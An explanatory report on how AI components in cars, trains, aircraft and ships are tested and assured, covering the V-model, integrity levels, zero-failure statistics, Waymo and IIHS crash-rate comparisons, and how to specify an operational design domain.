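# Testing and assuring AI in road vehicles, trains, aircraft and ships

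## What AI does in transport, and why the old way of proving safety does not fit it

Cars, trains, aircraft and ships have depended on software for decades. For most of that time, engineers wrote the software as explicit rules, such as applying the brakes if a train exceeds a certain speed. More recently, manufacturers have begun to add learned components, which are parts of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Nearly all of these are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. To build a network that detects people in camera images, engineers collect many images in which someone has marked the people. A training algorithm then adjusts the weights until the network's output matches the marks, without anyone writing rules for what a person looks like.

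Failing to detect a person is one of the most obvious hazards such a network can create. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a white paper for the US Department of Transportation, puts missed pedestrians and vehicles first among its examples of AI hazards. How much a miss matters depends on where the vehicle operates and whether a human is still watching, and both vary a good deal between modes of transport.

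### Where learned components work now

Robotaxis depend on AI most. Alphabet's Waymo carries passengers with nobody at the wheel in 15 markets and sells more than 500,000 rides a week, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how its system works. One part of the model fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects. A slower part, which combines vision and language, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path, and a separate onboard layer checks that path. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi go further, with "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo says purely end-to-end systems do not meet its safety standard,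 according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo competes with all three companies, which is a reason to give its view somewhat less weight.

Driverless cars can still have safety problems after they enter service. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of the company's cars drove into a construction zone and, a day later, another incident involved Highway Patrol vehicles. Waymo said nobody was hurt in the construction zone incident. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company then stopped freeway rides in every market but kept its city service running.

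Railways automated much earlier. Driverless metro projects date from the 1960s, but metros mostly run in tunnels or behind barriers, as International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) points out, and so can largely do without a detector of people on the track. An ordinary railway has level crossings, livestock and no fence. This is where the learned components come in, and most of them are still on trial:

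- In Czechia, the EDITA railcar ran more than 3,000 km with passengers on an open line between April and October 2025, at up to 60 km/h, and stopped for sheep, a hare, a doe and a car that ignored a crossing signal, according to its maker, AŽD (2025). The law still required a driver on hand to supervise, as AFP's *Czech driverless train hits open track* (2025) noted.
- In Germany, a Mireo train drove itself from depot to starting station and reacted to obstacles on the way. Siemens' *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* presents this as proof of feasibility, with standardisation and approval still ahead. Railvolution's *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* (2026) dates the presentation to 8 September 2026.
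- In the Netherlands, a train that parks itself stopped at least 15 m short of buffers and other trains, and slowed when a person stood in a protection zone around the track, as Europe's Rail's *Results of automatically stabling* (2026) records.

Copenhagen has ordered 226 trains for what Stadler (2026), one of the builders, calls the world's largest open railway with fully automated operation. The trains are not yet running. Warning systems that leave the driver in charge are further along, and Rail Vision (2026) has installed its obstacle detectors, which use machine learning, on Israel Railways locomotives.

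Aviation is at an earlier stage. The autopilots and collision-avoidance units on today's airliners are conventional software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the company Daedalean have studied two learned functions, one that guides landings from camera images and one that detects other aircraft. AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project* describes both as representative of future products, and AIN's *Joint machine learning and neural network study support EASA guidance* (2021) reports that the findings fed into draft guidance. Researchers have also trained small neural networks to replace the very large lookup tables that some collision-avoidance systems use to choose their advice. The rules for approving these uses are still being developed, and EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07).

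At sea, learned components mostly help with lookout. Several companies sell camera systems that detect and classify other vessels for the officer on watch, and a few of these systems also steer the ship. In 2022 the gas carrier Prism Courage sailed from Texas to South Korea with such a system steering for about half the voyage under crew supervision. The same year, Japan ran crewless-navigation trials under MEGURI2040, which *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (WMG, University of Warwick) describes as the country's flagship programme. Open water has fewer visual landmarks than a city street, and waves and wind make both position and motion harder to control.

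### Who is still watching

Each mode of transport has its own scale for how work is divided between human and machine. The table uses SAE International's J3016 standard for cars, the grades of automation (GoA) for trains, the AI levels in EASA's guidance for aircraft, and the four degrees of autonomy that the International Maritime Organization (IMO) used to classify ships in its 2021 review of its rules.

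| | Cars (SAE) | Trains (GoA) | Aircraft (EASA) | Ships (IMO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warnings and momentary help only | Driver runs on sight | AI gives information, no part in decisions | – |
| 1 | Steering or speed assistance | Driver drives, automatic protection can brake | AI assists the human | Some automated processes, crew in control |
| 2 | Steering and speed assistance, driver supervises | Train drives between stations, driver supervises | Human and AI work as a team | Remote control, crew on board |
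| 3 | System drives, human takes over on request | No driver, attendant on board | Advanced automation, human remote or absent | Remote control, no crew on board |
| 4 | System drives and provides its own fallback, within limits | No staff on board | – | Fully autonomous |
| 5 | As 4, without limits | – | – | – |

The rows are not equivalent across modes. A Level 2 car and a GoA 2 train both keep a supervising driver, while a degree 2 ship is under remote control. For cars, Levels 3 to 5 count as automated driving systems, and the "limits" at Level 4 are the operational design domain, meaning the stated places, speeds, weather and traffic the system is designed for. The scales show whether a human is there to act when the detector misses somebody, as on a Rail Vision locomotive but not in a Waymo car. They do not measure how well the system works. Keeping a human in the loop also brings hazards.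 Yu and colleagues argue that mixed operation has the problems of both human drivers and automation, plus a new class of mistakes that arise when the two interact.

### The V-model and the billion-hour target

The traditional way to show that a vehicle is safe starts from the harm and works down. For the hazard "train strikes a person on the track", engineers ask how severe it is and how often it may happen, and derive requirements from the answers. A train travelling at 60 km/h and braking at 1 m/s² needs about 139 m to stop, or 156 m with a one-second reaction time, so one requirement might be to detect a person on the track from at least 156 m away. The engineers split this into requirements for the camera, the detector and the brake controller, design each part, and write the code.

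Engineers then test each unit of code against its design, the assembled parts against the architecture, and the complete train against the original requirements. The process is called the V-model because it is drawn as a V, with each document on the left arm and the test against it directly opposite on the right. Engineers can trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the test that checks it.

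*Verification* is checking a system against its written requirements. *Validation* is checking that the requirements, and the system that follows them, are right for the real world. For example, if the requirements cover only people standing on the track, a train can pass verification and still kill someone lying there. *Assurance* is all the evidence and argument that justifies confidence in the system's safety.

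Gurnik, Matowicki and colleagues (2026), in *The Latest Advancements in Fully Automated Train Operation*, apply the method to EDITA. They drew more than 20 use cases from European project documents and turned each into a test scenario with a correct reaction and a way to check it. The tests progress from the bench to the vehicle to the line. Comparing the use cases with the current European specification, they found gaps in localisation and in the integration of perception, and had to propose interim solutions. Some of this is because the specification is new, but it seems significant that perception is one of the areas it does not fully cover.

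How much rigour the V needs depends on an integrity level, a graded target for how rarely a safety function may fail. In aviation, a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which regulators read as about one in 10⁹ flight hours. This figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of those, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has around a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided that rate equally among them, giving 10⁻⁹ each.

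Rail has four safety integrity levels (SIL). For SIL 4, the strictest, the tolerable rate of dangerous failures is between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ per hour for each function. The upper limit is equivalent to one failure in about 11,400 years of continuous running. Cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D, which engineers assign based on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises, and how well the driver could control it. If a car has no driver, the safe assumption is that nobody could control the situation.

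For software, the level sets how disciplined development must be, rather than a failure rate like these. This is because hardware wears out at random, while a program does the same thing every time and either contains a design mistake or doesn't. Aviation's scale, the design assurance level (DAL), runs from A to E. Under the standard DO-178C, a level A program must meet 71 objectives and a level D program 26. At level A, the tests must show that every condition in every branch of the code can change the outcome by itself. The scheme relies on the inference that people who wrote down what they wanted, traced it to code and exercised all the code have probably left few mistakes behind.

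### What happens when the detector goes through the V

Most of an automated train still fits this scheme. On EDITA, the automatic driving module must always respect the limits of the European Train Control System (ETCS), the conventional protection system for speed and signals. But Gurnik and colleagues also note that ETCS was not designed to detect obstacles. The old, well-verified part of the train cannot detect a person on the track, so that task depends entirely on the detector.

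The difficulty starts at the top of the V, where engineers write the requirements. They can write a complete requirement for brake pressure, but not for recognising a person, because it would have to cover wheelchairs, umbrellas, carnival costumes, a track worker bent double, a child half hidden by a post, and always another case. In 2018 a test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, then classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. The sensors had worked, but the designers had not specified that people might cross away from a crosswalk.

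One alternative is to specify how well the detector must perform instead of what a person looks like. For example, it must find 99.9% of the people in a given set of test images. Engineers can verify this, but the requirement is only as good as the match between those images and the railway, and someone must argue for that match. A fixed set of tests also gives manufacturers an incentive to tune their systems to it, a risk the International Transport Forum raises for predefined driving scenarios.

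Further down, traceability fails. Each unit in a typical network computes something like

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are inputs and the w's and b are weights. The program that does this is a few short loops, and every image runs through all of them. A handful of photographs would therefore execute every line and take both sides of the only branch. By the old measure the testing would be complete, and the engineers would have learned almost nothing about people in wheelchairs. Whatever the network has picked up about wheelchairs is spread over the weights, and no engineer can point to the line of code, or the weight, that fulfils the requirement.

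Design choices affect how easily engineers can test and check a driving system. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes how the industry first relied on separate modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, and how Waymo itself moved to fewer, larger models. Engineers can test a separate pedestrian detector on its own. Waymo's model partly makes up for the loss of such modules because it still outputs explicit objects and road layout that other software can check. A network that goes straight from pixels to steering may have no output that means "person".

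Ordinary testing also relies on similar inputs producing similar behaviour. If code treats all speeds between 50 and 60 km/h in the same way, one test at 55 covers the range. Neural networks have no such ranges, so a correct answer on one image does not guarantee a correct answer on a nearly identical one. Suppose a detector has a single layer and its score is the sum of wᵢxᵢ over n pixel values, where every weight has the same magnitude m. If each pixel value shifts by a tiny amount ε in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by ε·m·n. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel and typically change the score by ε·m·√n. A colour image of a million pixels has n = 3,000,000, so the deliberate change has about 1,700 times the effect of the random one, though a person might notice neither. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy gave this explanation in 2014 for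 why imperceptible edits to images can fool networks. Real networks have many layers, but they respond to small changes similarly enough for the argument to apply. Rain and glare do not change pixels specifically to lower the score, so they are far less likely than an attack to cause such a large drop.

There is even less basis for trusting a classifier's output on images far from its training data. Many classifiers end with a step that turns raw scores s into shares, pₖ = e^{sₖ} / Σⱼ e^{sⱼ}. If the choices are "person", "vehicle" and "background", the three shares add up to one for any photograph, and the formula has no term for "unlike all the training data". Engineers call the gap between training conditions and conditions in use distribution shift. EDITA's season of correct stops, which AŽD's chief executive takes as proof that the technology works, amounts to perhaps a hundred hours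 of driving, against a SIL 4 band that starts at a hundred million, and it all took place on one rural line between spring and autumn. The list of stops also includes only things the system detected, so it would omit a hare that the system missed and that got away. AŽD evidently sees the weather problem, since it has begun testing sensors in the harsh climate near the Gotthard Tunnel in Switzerland.

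Such a miss is also a problem for the integrity levels, because SIL and ASIL targets for failing parts do not cover it. The camera, processor and code can all work as intended while the system fails to detect the person. The car industry has a separate standard for this kind of hazard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality".

Retraining casts doubt on the evidence engineers have already gathered. When they change a conventional program, they trace the altered lines to the affected requirements and repeat those tests. Retraining a detector on pictures of snow can alter every weight, so it may also change the results for people in summer, and engineers cannot trace which old tests are still valid. Retraining is also routine. Waymo describes a continuous cycle of flagging poor driving, labelling the data, retraining, and validating the new version in simulation and against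 its safety framework. The law presents a similar problem, because countries approve vehicles under one set of rules and license drivers under another, and the International Transport Forum concludes that neither suits a vehicle whose software is the driver. The manufacturer can also replace that software overnight. Yu and colleagues accordingly divide assurance between design time and operation, and continue searching in service for hazards that nobody found during design.

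## How much operating experience would prove safety, and what robotaxi records show

Engineers who cannot trace a detector's behaviour through its weights can still put the vehicle into service and count the accidents. This method works the same way for a neural network as for a brake pad, but it takes a lot of driving. EDITA, the Czech railcar, ran with passengers for perhaps a hundred hours. Even if it missed nothing in that time, the record would show with 95% confidence only that it fails less often than about once every 33 hours.

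### The zero-failure rule

That figure comes from a short formula. Suppose a car has the same small probability R of a fatal crash in every mile, and that one mile has no influence on the next. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − R)ⁿ, which for small R is very nearly e^(−Rn). Now suppose the car has driven n miles with no fatal crash. If its true rate were R or worse, the chance of such a clean record would be at most e^(−Rn). Once that chance falls to 5%, we can rule out R with 95% confidence. For any confidence level C, setting e^(−Rn) equal to 1 − C and solving gives

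n = −ln(1 − C) / R.

At 95% confidence the top of the fraction is almost exactly 3, so the distance needed is three divided by the rate.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US road death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving nonstop at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do so without a single death. Even then, the test would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. Showing that they are 20% better, with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. *Driving to Safety* concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone.

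Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ flight hours is much harder to demonstrate through operating experience. It would take 3 billion flight hours (3 ÷ 10⁻⁹) with no failures and no changes to the software. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a thousand years.

Two 1993 papers worked out the consequences of numbers like these. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA looked for ways to avoid the long test. One way is to run several separately written versions of a program, so that the system fails only if they all fail together, and to multiply their small failure rates. This is valid only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argued that demonstrating independence would take as much testing as demonstrating the original target.

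*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, shows that someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate and sees a system run for t hours without failing should put the chance of another s failure-free hours at t / (t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so a hundred failure-free hours on the Czech line would justify even odds of another hundred.

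Of course, nobody starts with no idea. Engineers have reviewed the design, tested the parts and run simulations before the first passenger boards. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method that Strigini and Xingyu Zhao, among others, have applied to self-driving cars, gives credit for this earlier evidence while assuming as little as possible about it. Say the assessors are willing to state one thing, which is that they are θ sure the car's fatal crash rate is ε or lower, where ε is well below the target R. Many different sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable one. It places all the favourable belief exactly at ε and the rest just above R, where a car misses the target but has the best chance of a clean record by luck. After n clean miles, the confidence that the car meets the target is

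θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−Rn)).

If the target is RAND's 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and assessors are already 90% sure the car is at least ten times safer than that, they reach 95% confidence after about 76 million miles without a fatal crash, instead of 275 million. If they are only 50% sure, they need 300 million, which is more than the simple rule requires. Prior evidence therefore reduces the mileage needed only if it is already strong, and someone has to justify the 90%. A fatal crash would also cut the odds in the car's favour at least tenfold, because a car ten times safer than the target is ten times less likely to have one.

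Injury rates can be tested over far fewer miles than death rates because injuries are more common. Kalra and Paddock used a human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about 70 times the death rate, which gives a zero-failure distance of only 3.9 million miles. Robotaxis passed that distance some time ago.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in five metropolitan areas, led by Phoenix with 92 million and the San Francisco Bay Area with 82 million. In a September 2026 post, Waymo called the results "unequivocal" and said its cars had avoided 841 injury crashes. It publishes the underlying counts on its data hub. The table compares the crashes its cars were in, regardless of fault, with Waymo's estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance.

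| Crash outcome or type | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
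| Injury, motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Injury, one vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The first three rows of counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation, the standard method for rare events, with the human rate treated as known. Waymo's method also allows for uncertainty in the human rate, but this makes almost no difference because human drivers cover billions of miles in these cities.

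The intervals are narrow enough that chance cannot explain any of these reductions, but they account only for chance. If the human benchmark is wrong by a third, the whole interval shifts, so most of the argument about Waymo's record is about how to build that benchmark.

Waymo's researchers start from state records of crashes that police attended and official estimates of miles driven, for the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven little. Since crash rates differ between neighbourhoods, they weight each small area by how much of Waymo's driving takes place there. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a robotaxi fleet's record includes each of its own vehicles that crashes. In 2022 US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles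 per million miles. Comparing Waymo's rate with the first figure makes Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it should.

The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68. Without this correction, the overall injury reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the figures for airbag and serious-injury crashes, and those reductions are just as large, so the result does not depend on the correction. For crashes that only damage property, the hub puts the unreported share at 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which is a good reason to concentrate on injuries.

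The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched Waymo's car. Waymo drops these to match police records, which do not list vehicles that nothing touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes an October 2025 crash that began when a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right-hand lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. That crash would not count against Waymo. Such cases are probably rare, but stopping in the wrong place is the type of mistake Waymo's cars seem most prone to.

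### The insurers' study

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, published its own comparison. It matters because Waymo's staff did not choose the method, though IIHS still had to use Waymo's mileage. The crash data came from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. At first the order covered practically any physical contact. Waymo reported 797 crashes in one six-month period, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). On Waymo's figures, about 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects changed the speed of either vehicle by less than 1 mph, and people rarely call the police about such minor contact. An amendment in June 2025 raised the threshold closer to the one that applies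 to human drivers, but the IIHS study covers July 2021 to December 2024.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, therefore had to sort the reports by hand. They merged duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then removed incidents that happened off public roads, while a human was driving, or that were not really crashes, such as a car being hit by a parking gate. That left 736 from all companies. The three researchers read the written account of each one and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. Two of the three had to agree. They answered yes for 80 incidents and maybe for 79. Counting both, 22% of the reports were comparable with human crashes.

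Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a rate only for its cars. They had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million over 222 billion non-freeway miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate per million | Human rate per million | Difference |
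|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure is based on two crashes, so the true rate there could have been anywhere from an eighth to nearly four times the human rate. We can therefore conclude almost nothing about Austin. Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix than humans did, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mix of cities changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

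How the incidents are sorted affects the result far more. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 incidents, and the IIHS researchers counted 64 of those as crashes a person would report. For Waymo merely to match the human rate, about 203 would have to count. The researchers' judgements, based on vague and partly redacted accounts, could be wrong in many cases, but probably not in 139, all in the same direction. If all 372 counted, the rate would be 7.4 per million miles, nearly double the human figure. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University who has advised NHTSA, has argued from early crash reports that robotaxis crash more often than human drivers, and raw counts could support that view.

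Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgements against police involvement. Police were mentioned in the federal data for 68% of the incidents rated reportable and 16% of those rated not reportable. This suggests the researchers sorted incidents consistently and, if anything, rated too many as reportable.

The two studies disagree most about San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Dividing the IIHS figures by 0.68, to allow for unreported crashes, almost closes the gap in Phoenix (1.96 against Waymo's benchmark of 1.95) and Los Angeles (2.54 against 2.49), but leaves 1.87 against 6.71 in San Francisco. Much of the remaining gap is probably due to location. The IIHS human figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove within the dense city and weights its benchmark towards the streets it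 uses. This makes the IIHS comparison unfavourable to Waymo. Still, a benchmark more than three times higher is a large adjustment, and Waymo's researchers helped develop the method behind it. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% below even the lower IIHS figure, although that is based on five crashes.

### Deaths

The rule that began this calculation was about deaths, and Waymo's mileage is now almost exactly the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock asked for. But theirs was the distance for a record without any deaths, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. By late August 2026 there had been three, as Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (2026) counted them, and none was considered Waymo's fault:

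- In January 2025 in San Francisco, a human driver crashed into stationary traffic that included an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- In September 2025 a motorcyclist hit the back of an empty Waymo that was slowing to turn. The motorcyclist fell into the road and was hit by a car, which fled, according to the federal report summarised in *Data* (2026).
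- In August 2026 in Dallas, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported.

The Dallas crash happened after the June cut-off and outside the five areas in Waymo's data, so the 271.3 million miles include two fatal crashes. When a record includes failures, a larger number replaces the 3 in the zero-failure rule. That number is 4.74 for one failure, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. Two fatal crashes give an observed rate of 0.74 per 100 million miles and a 95% upper bound of 2.3 per 100 million miles (6.30 / 271.3 million).

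Waymo's figure counts its vehicles in fatal crashes, mostly on city streets, so it should not be compared with RAND's 1.09, which counts deaths on all roads. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in the four urban areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, Waymo's vehicles would have been in six fatal crashes over the distance they drove, instead of two. If Waymo's true rate matched the human one, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%, so the data suggest fewer fatal crashes but narrowly miss the usual standard of proof. Waymo covers about 4 million miles a week, so a few more weeks of driving could settle the question either way. Some 14 million more miles in these cities without a fatal crash would have brought the upper bound on its rate below the human rate. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate comparison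 of fatal crashes.

Counting only the crashes that Waymo caused would reduce the total to zero and the upper bound to 1.1 per 100 million. The human figure would then also have to exclude drivers who were hit through no fault of their own, but the IIHS data do not identify them.

### Objections to the comparison

Some critics object that Waymo's cars are new and full of sensors, while the human-driven fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the figures mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Waymo answers with insurance data from a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles. Its cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the whole human-driven fleet, and 86% and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains very little of the difference. The pattern of crashes also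 suggests that emergency braking isn't the main reason, because it mainly stops a car from running into the one in front, and Waymo's biggest reduction is at intersections. I would find this reply convincing if Waymo hadn't taken part in the study, so an independent repeat would be worth having.

 

Waymo's cars also drive many miles with nobody inside, which lowers their injury figures because there are fewer people to hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reported that nearly half of Waymo's California miles in the third quarter of 2026 carried no passenger. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car, and 25 of those 31 damaged property only, compared with 18 of the 33 with people on board. However, empty cars cannot explain the 82% reduction in crashes that deployed an airbag, because airbags deploy whether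 or not anyone is in the car.

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate safety dashboards can work as public relations that play down edge cases, embarrassing traffic jams and minor incidents, according to Infobae. A low average can indeed hide a specific fault, so it helps to examine individual crashes. Understanding AI did this for 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 12 somebody hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. Almost all of Waymo's mistakes came from excessive caution. However, those accounts come from Waymo, and blame is not always clear. After a collision in Denver in August 2026, two drivers said a Waymo had stopped for no reason, while the company said it had stopped for a pedestrian. Police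 cited the driver at the back. Counting every crash regardless of fault, as both Waymo and IIHS do, avoids settling such disputes.

The comparison also depends on which humans are chosen. The average human crash rate includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues warn that beating it does not make a robotaxi "safe". Sober, attentive drivers would be a tougher standard, but nobody records how many miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in the same way. Waymo does not claim that its crash statistics show its cars are safe enough. It makes that judgement before release, through a separate safety case.

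### Other operators, new software and new cities

The IIHS sample includes 141 incidents from Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, 53 from Amazon's Zoox and 54 from other companies, but none of these companies published the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. IIHS wants the federal government to require companies to report mileage by month and place, with driverless miles separate from supervised ones. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said the present system "isn't good enough" to monitor a large-scale expansion. Reading every report by hand will also become impractical as fleets grow.

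Waymo's own record has a different weakness. The zero-failure rule and related methods assume a constant failure rate, but the 271 million miles combine years of different software and hardware. Waymo replies that researchers pool different versions of emergency braking in the same way, and that splitting the data would weaken the statistics. Both points are true, and the pooled data do show how much harm the service has done so far. But a regulator deciding about next month's software needs to know how safe that version will be.

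Suppose a release stays on the road for four weeks and covers 16 million miles. Human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes over that distance, so a release as dangerous as a human would show up quickly. They would have only 3.4 serious-injury crashes, so even a release with no such crashes would provide barely enough evidence that it was safer than a human. They would have 0.35 fatal crashes, too few for the release's own miles to provide useful evidence. Those miles also couldn't reveal a doubling of Waymo's present serious-injury rate, which would still produce only about a third of a crash in four weeks. Crash counts can catch a disastrous update but will miss a less severe decline in safety, which is one reason to search for rare failures deliberately.

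New places raise a similar problem. Waymo's results in Atlanta are encouraging. In a post, the company reported 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles there, and Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan said in the same post that consistency across locations supports the conclusions. Waymo also had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only 1.2 over the same distance, and would have none about 30% of the time.

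The data come from cities with almost no snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways. Even if it included them, the construction-zone incidents behind California's freeway ban would not have counted, because they involved no collisions, according to a Waymo spokesperson in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). A car can therefore drive among road workers repeatedly without adding to the crash statistics.

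## Writing down what safe behaviour means

To call Waymo's drive through a construction zone unsafe, we need some idea of what the cars should have done instead. Engineers have to write this down before a car goes into service, starting with where and in what conditions it may drive.

### Where the car may drive

These conditions make up the car's operational design domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, also counts time of day and the presence or absence of certain road features as conditions. The international standard ISO 34503 sorts such conditions into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environment (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own speed). Engineers set a limit for each.

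The NTSB, which investigates US transport accidents, recorded the limits Uber had set for its test cars in Tempe, Arizona, where one of them killed a pedestrian in 2018. The right-hand column adds the questions a tester would still have to ask.

| Condition | Uber's limit in Tempe | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Routes mapped in advance, such as an 11.2-mile loop | What to do if roadworks change the route |
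| Road type | Urban and rural roads, no highways | Which kinds of junction |
| Speed | Up to 45 mph | Whether the limit drops at night |
| Weather | Most conditions, but no heavy rain or snow | How much rain is heavy |
| Surface | Dry or wet, no accumulated snow | Whether standing water counts |
| Light | No restriction | Whether unlit roads are acceptable |
| Other road users | No limit listed | Where people cross the road |

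The software itself enforced the map and would not start anywhere else, but the human operators had to watch the weather. An entry that engineers could test, and a car could enforce, would look more like this:

> The car may drive in rain of up to 7.5 mm per hour, averaged over one minute by its own sensor. In heavier rain, it accepts no new passengers and ends the current trip at the next legal parking place.

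This states a limit, a way to measure it and what happens when the car reaches it.

The last row of the table is harder to fill in because a company can keep its cars out of the snow but cannot stop people crossing wherever they like. Near the site of the Tempe crash, the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours along about 500 feet of road with no sidewalk, though a nearby concert probably raised the number. Any car on that road would meet people between crossings, whether or not its design accounted for them.

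### Faults, and harm without a fault

Once engineers know the conditions, they look for hazards. The car industry's standard for faults, ISO 26262, covers parts that break and programs that contain mistakes. Engineers take each function of the car, ask how it could fail, and combine each failure with a driving situation. For example, in a driverless car in a city, the camera image might freeze as the car approaches a person on a crossing, and the car would keep driving by the old image.

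They then score the combination on the three factors behind the ASIL levels: severity (S0 to S3), exposure (E0 to E4) and controllability (C0 to C3). A frozen image could kill someone, so it scores S3. City cars regularly meet people on crossings (E4), and nobody on board can take over (C3). As long as no score is zero, the standard's lookup table amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D (the strictest level), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality control. The frozen image totals 10, which gives ASIL D. With an attentive driver at the wheel, engineers might choose C2 and get ASIL C.

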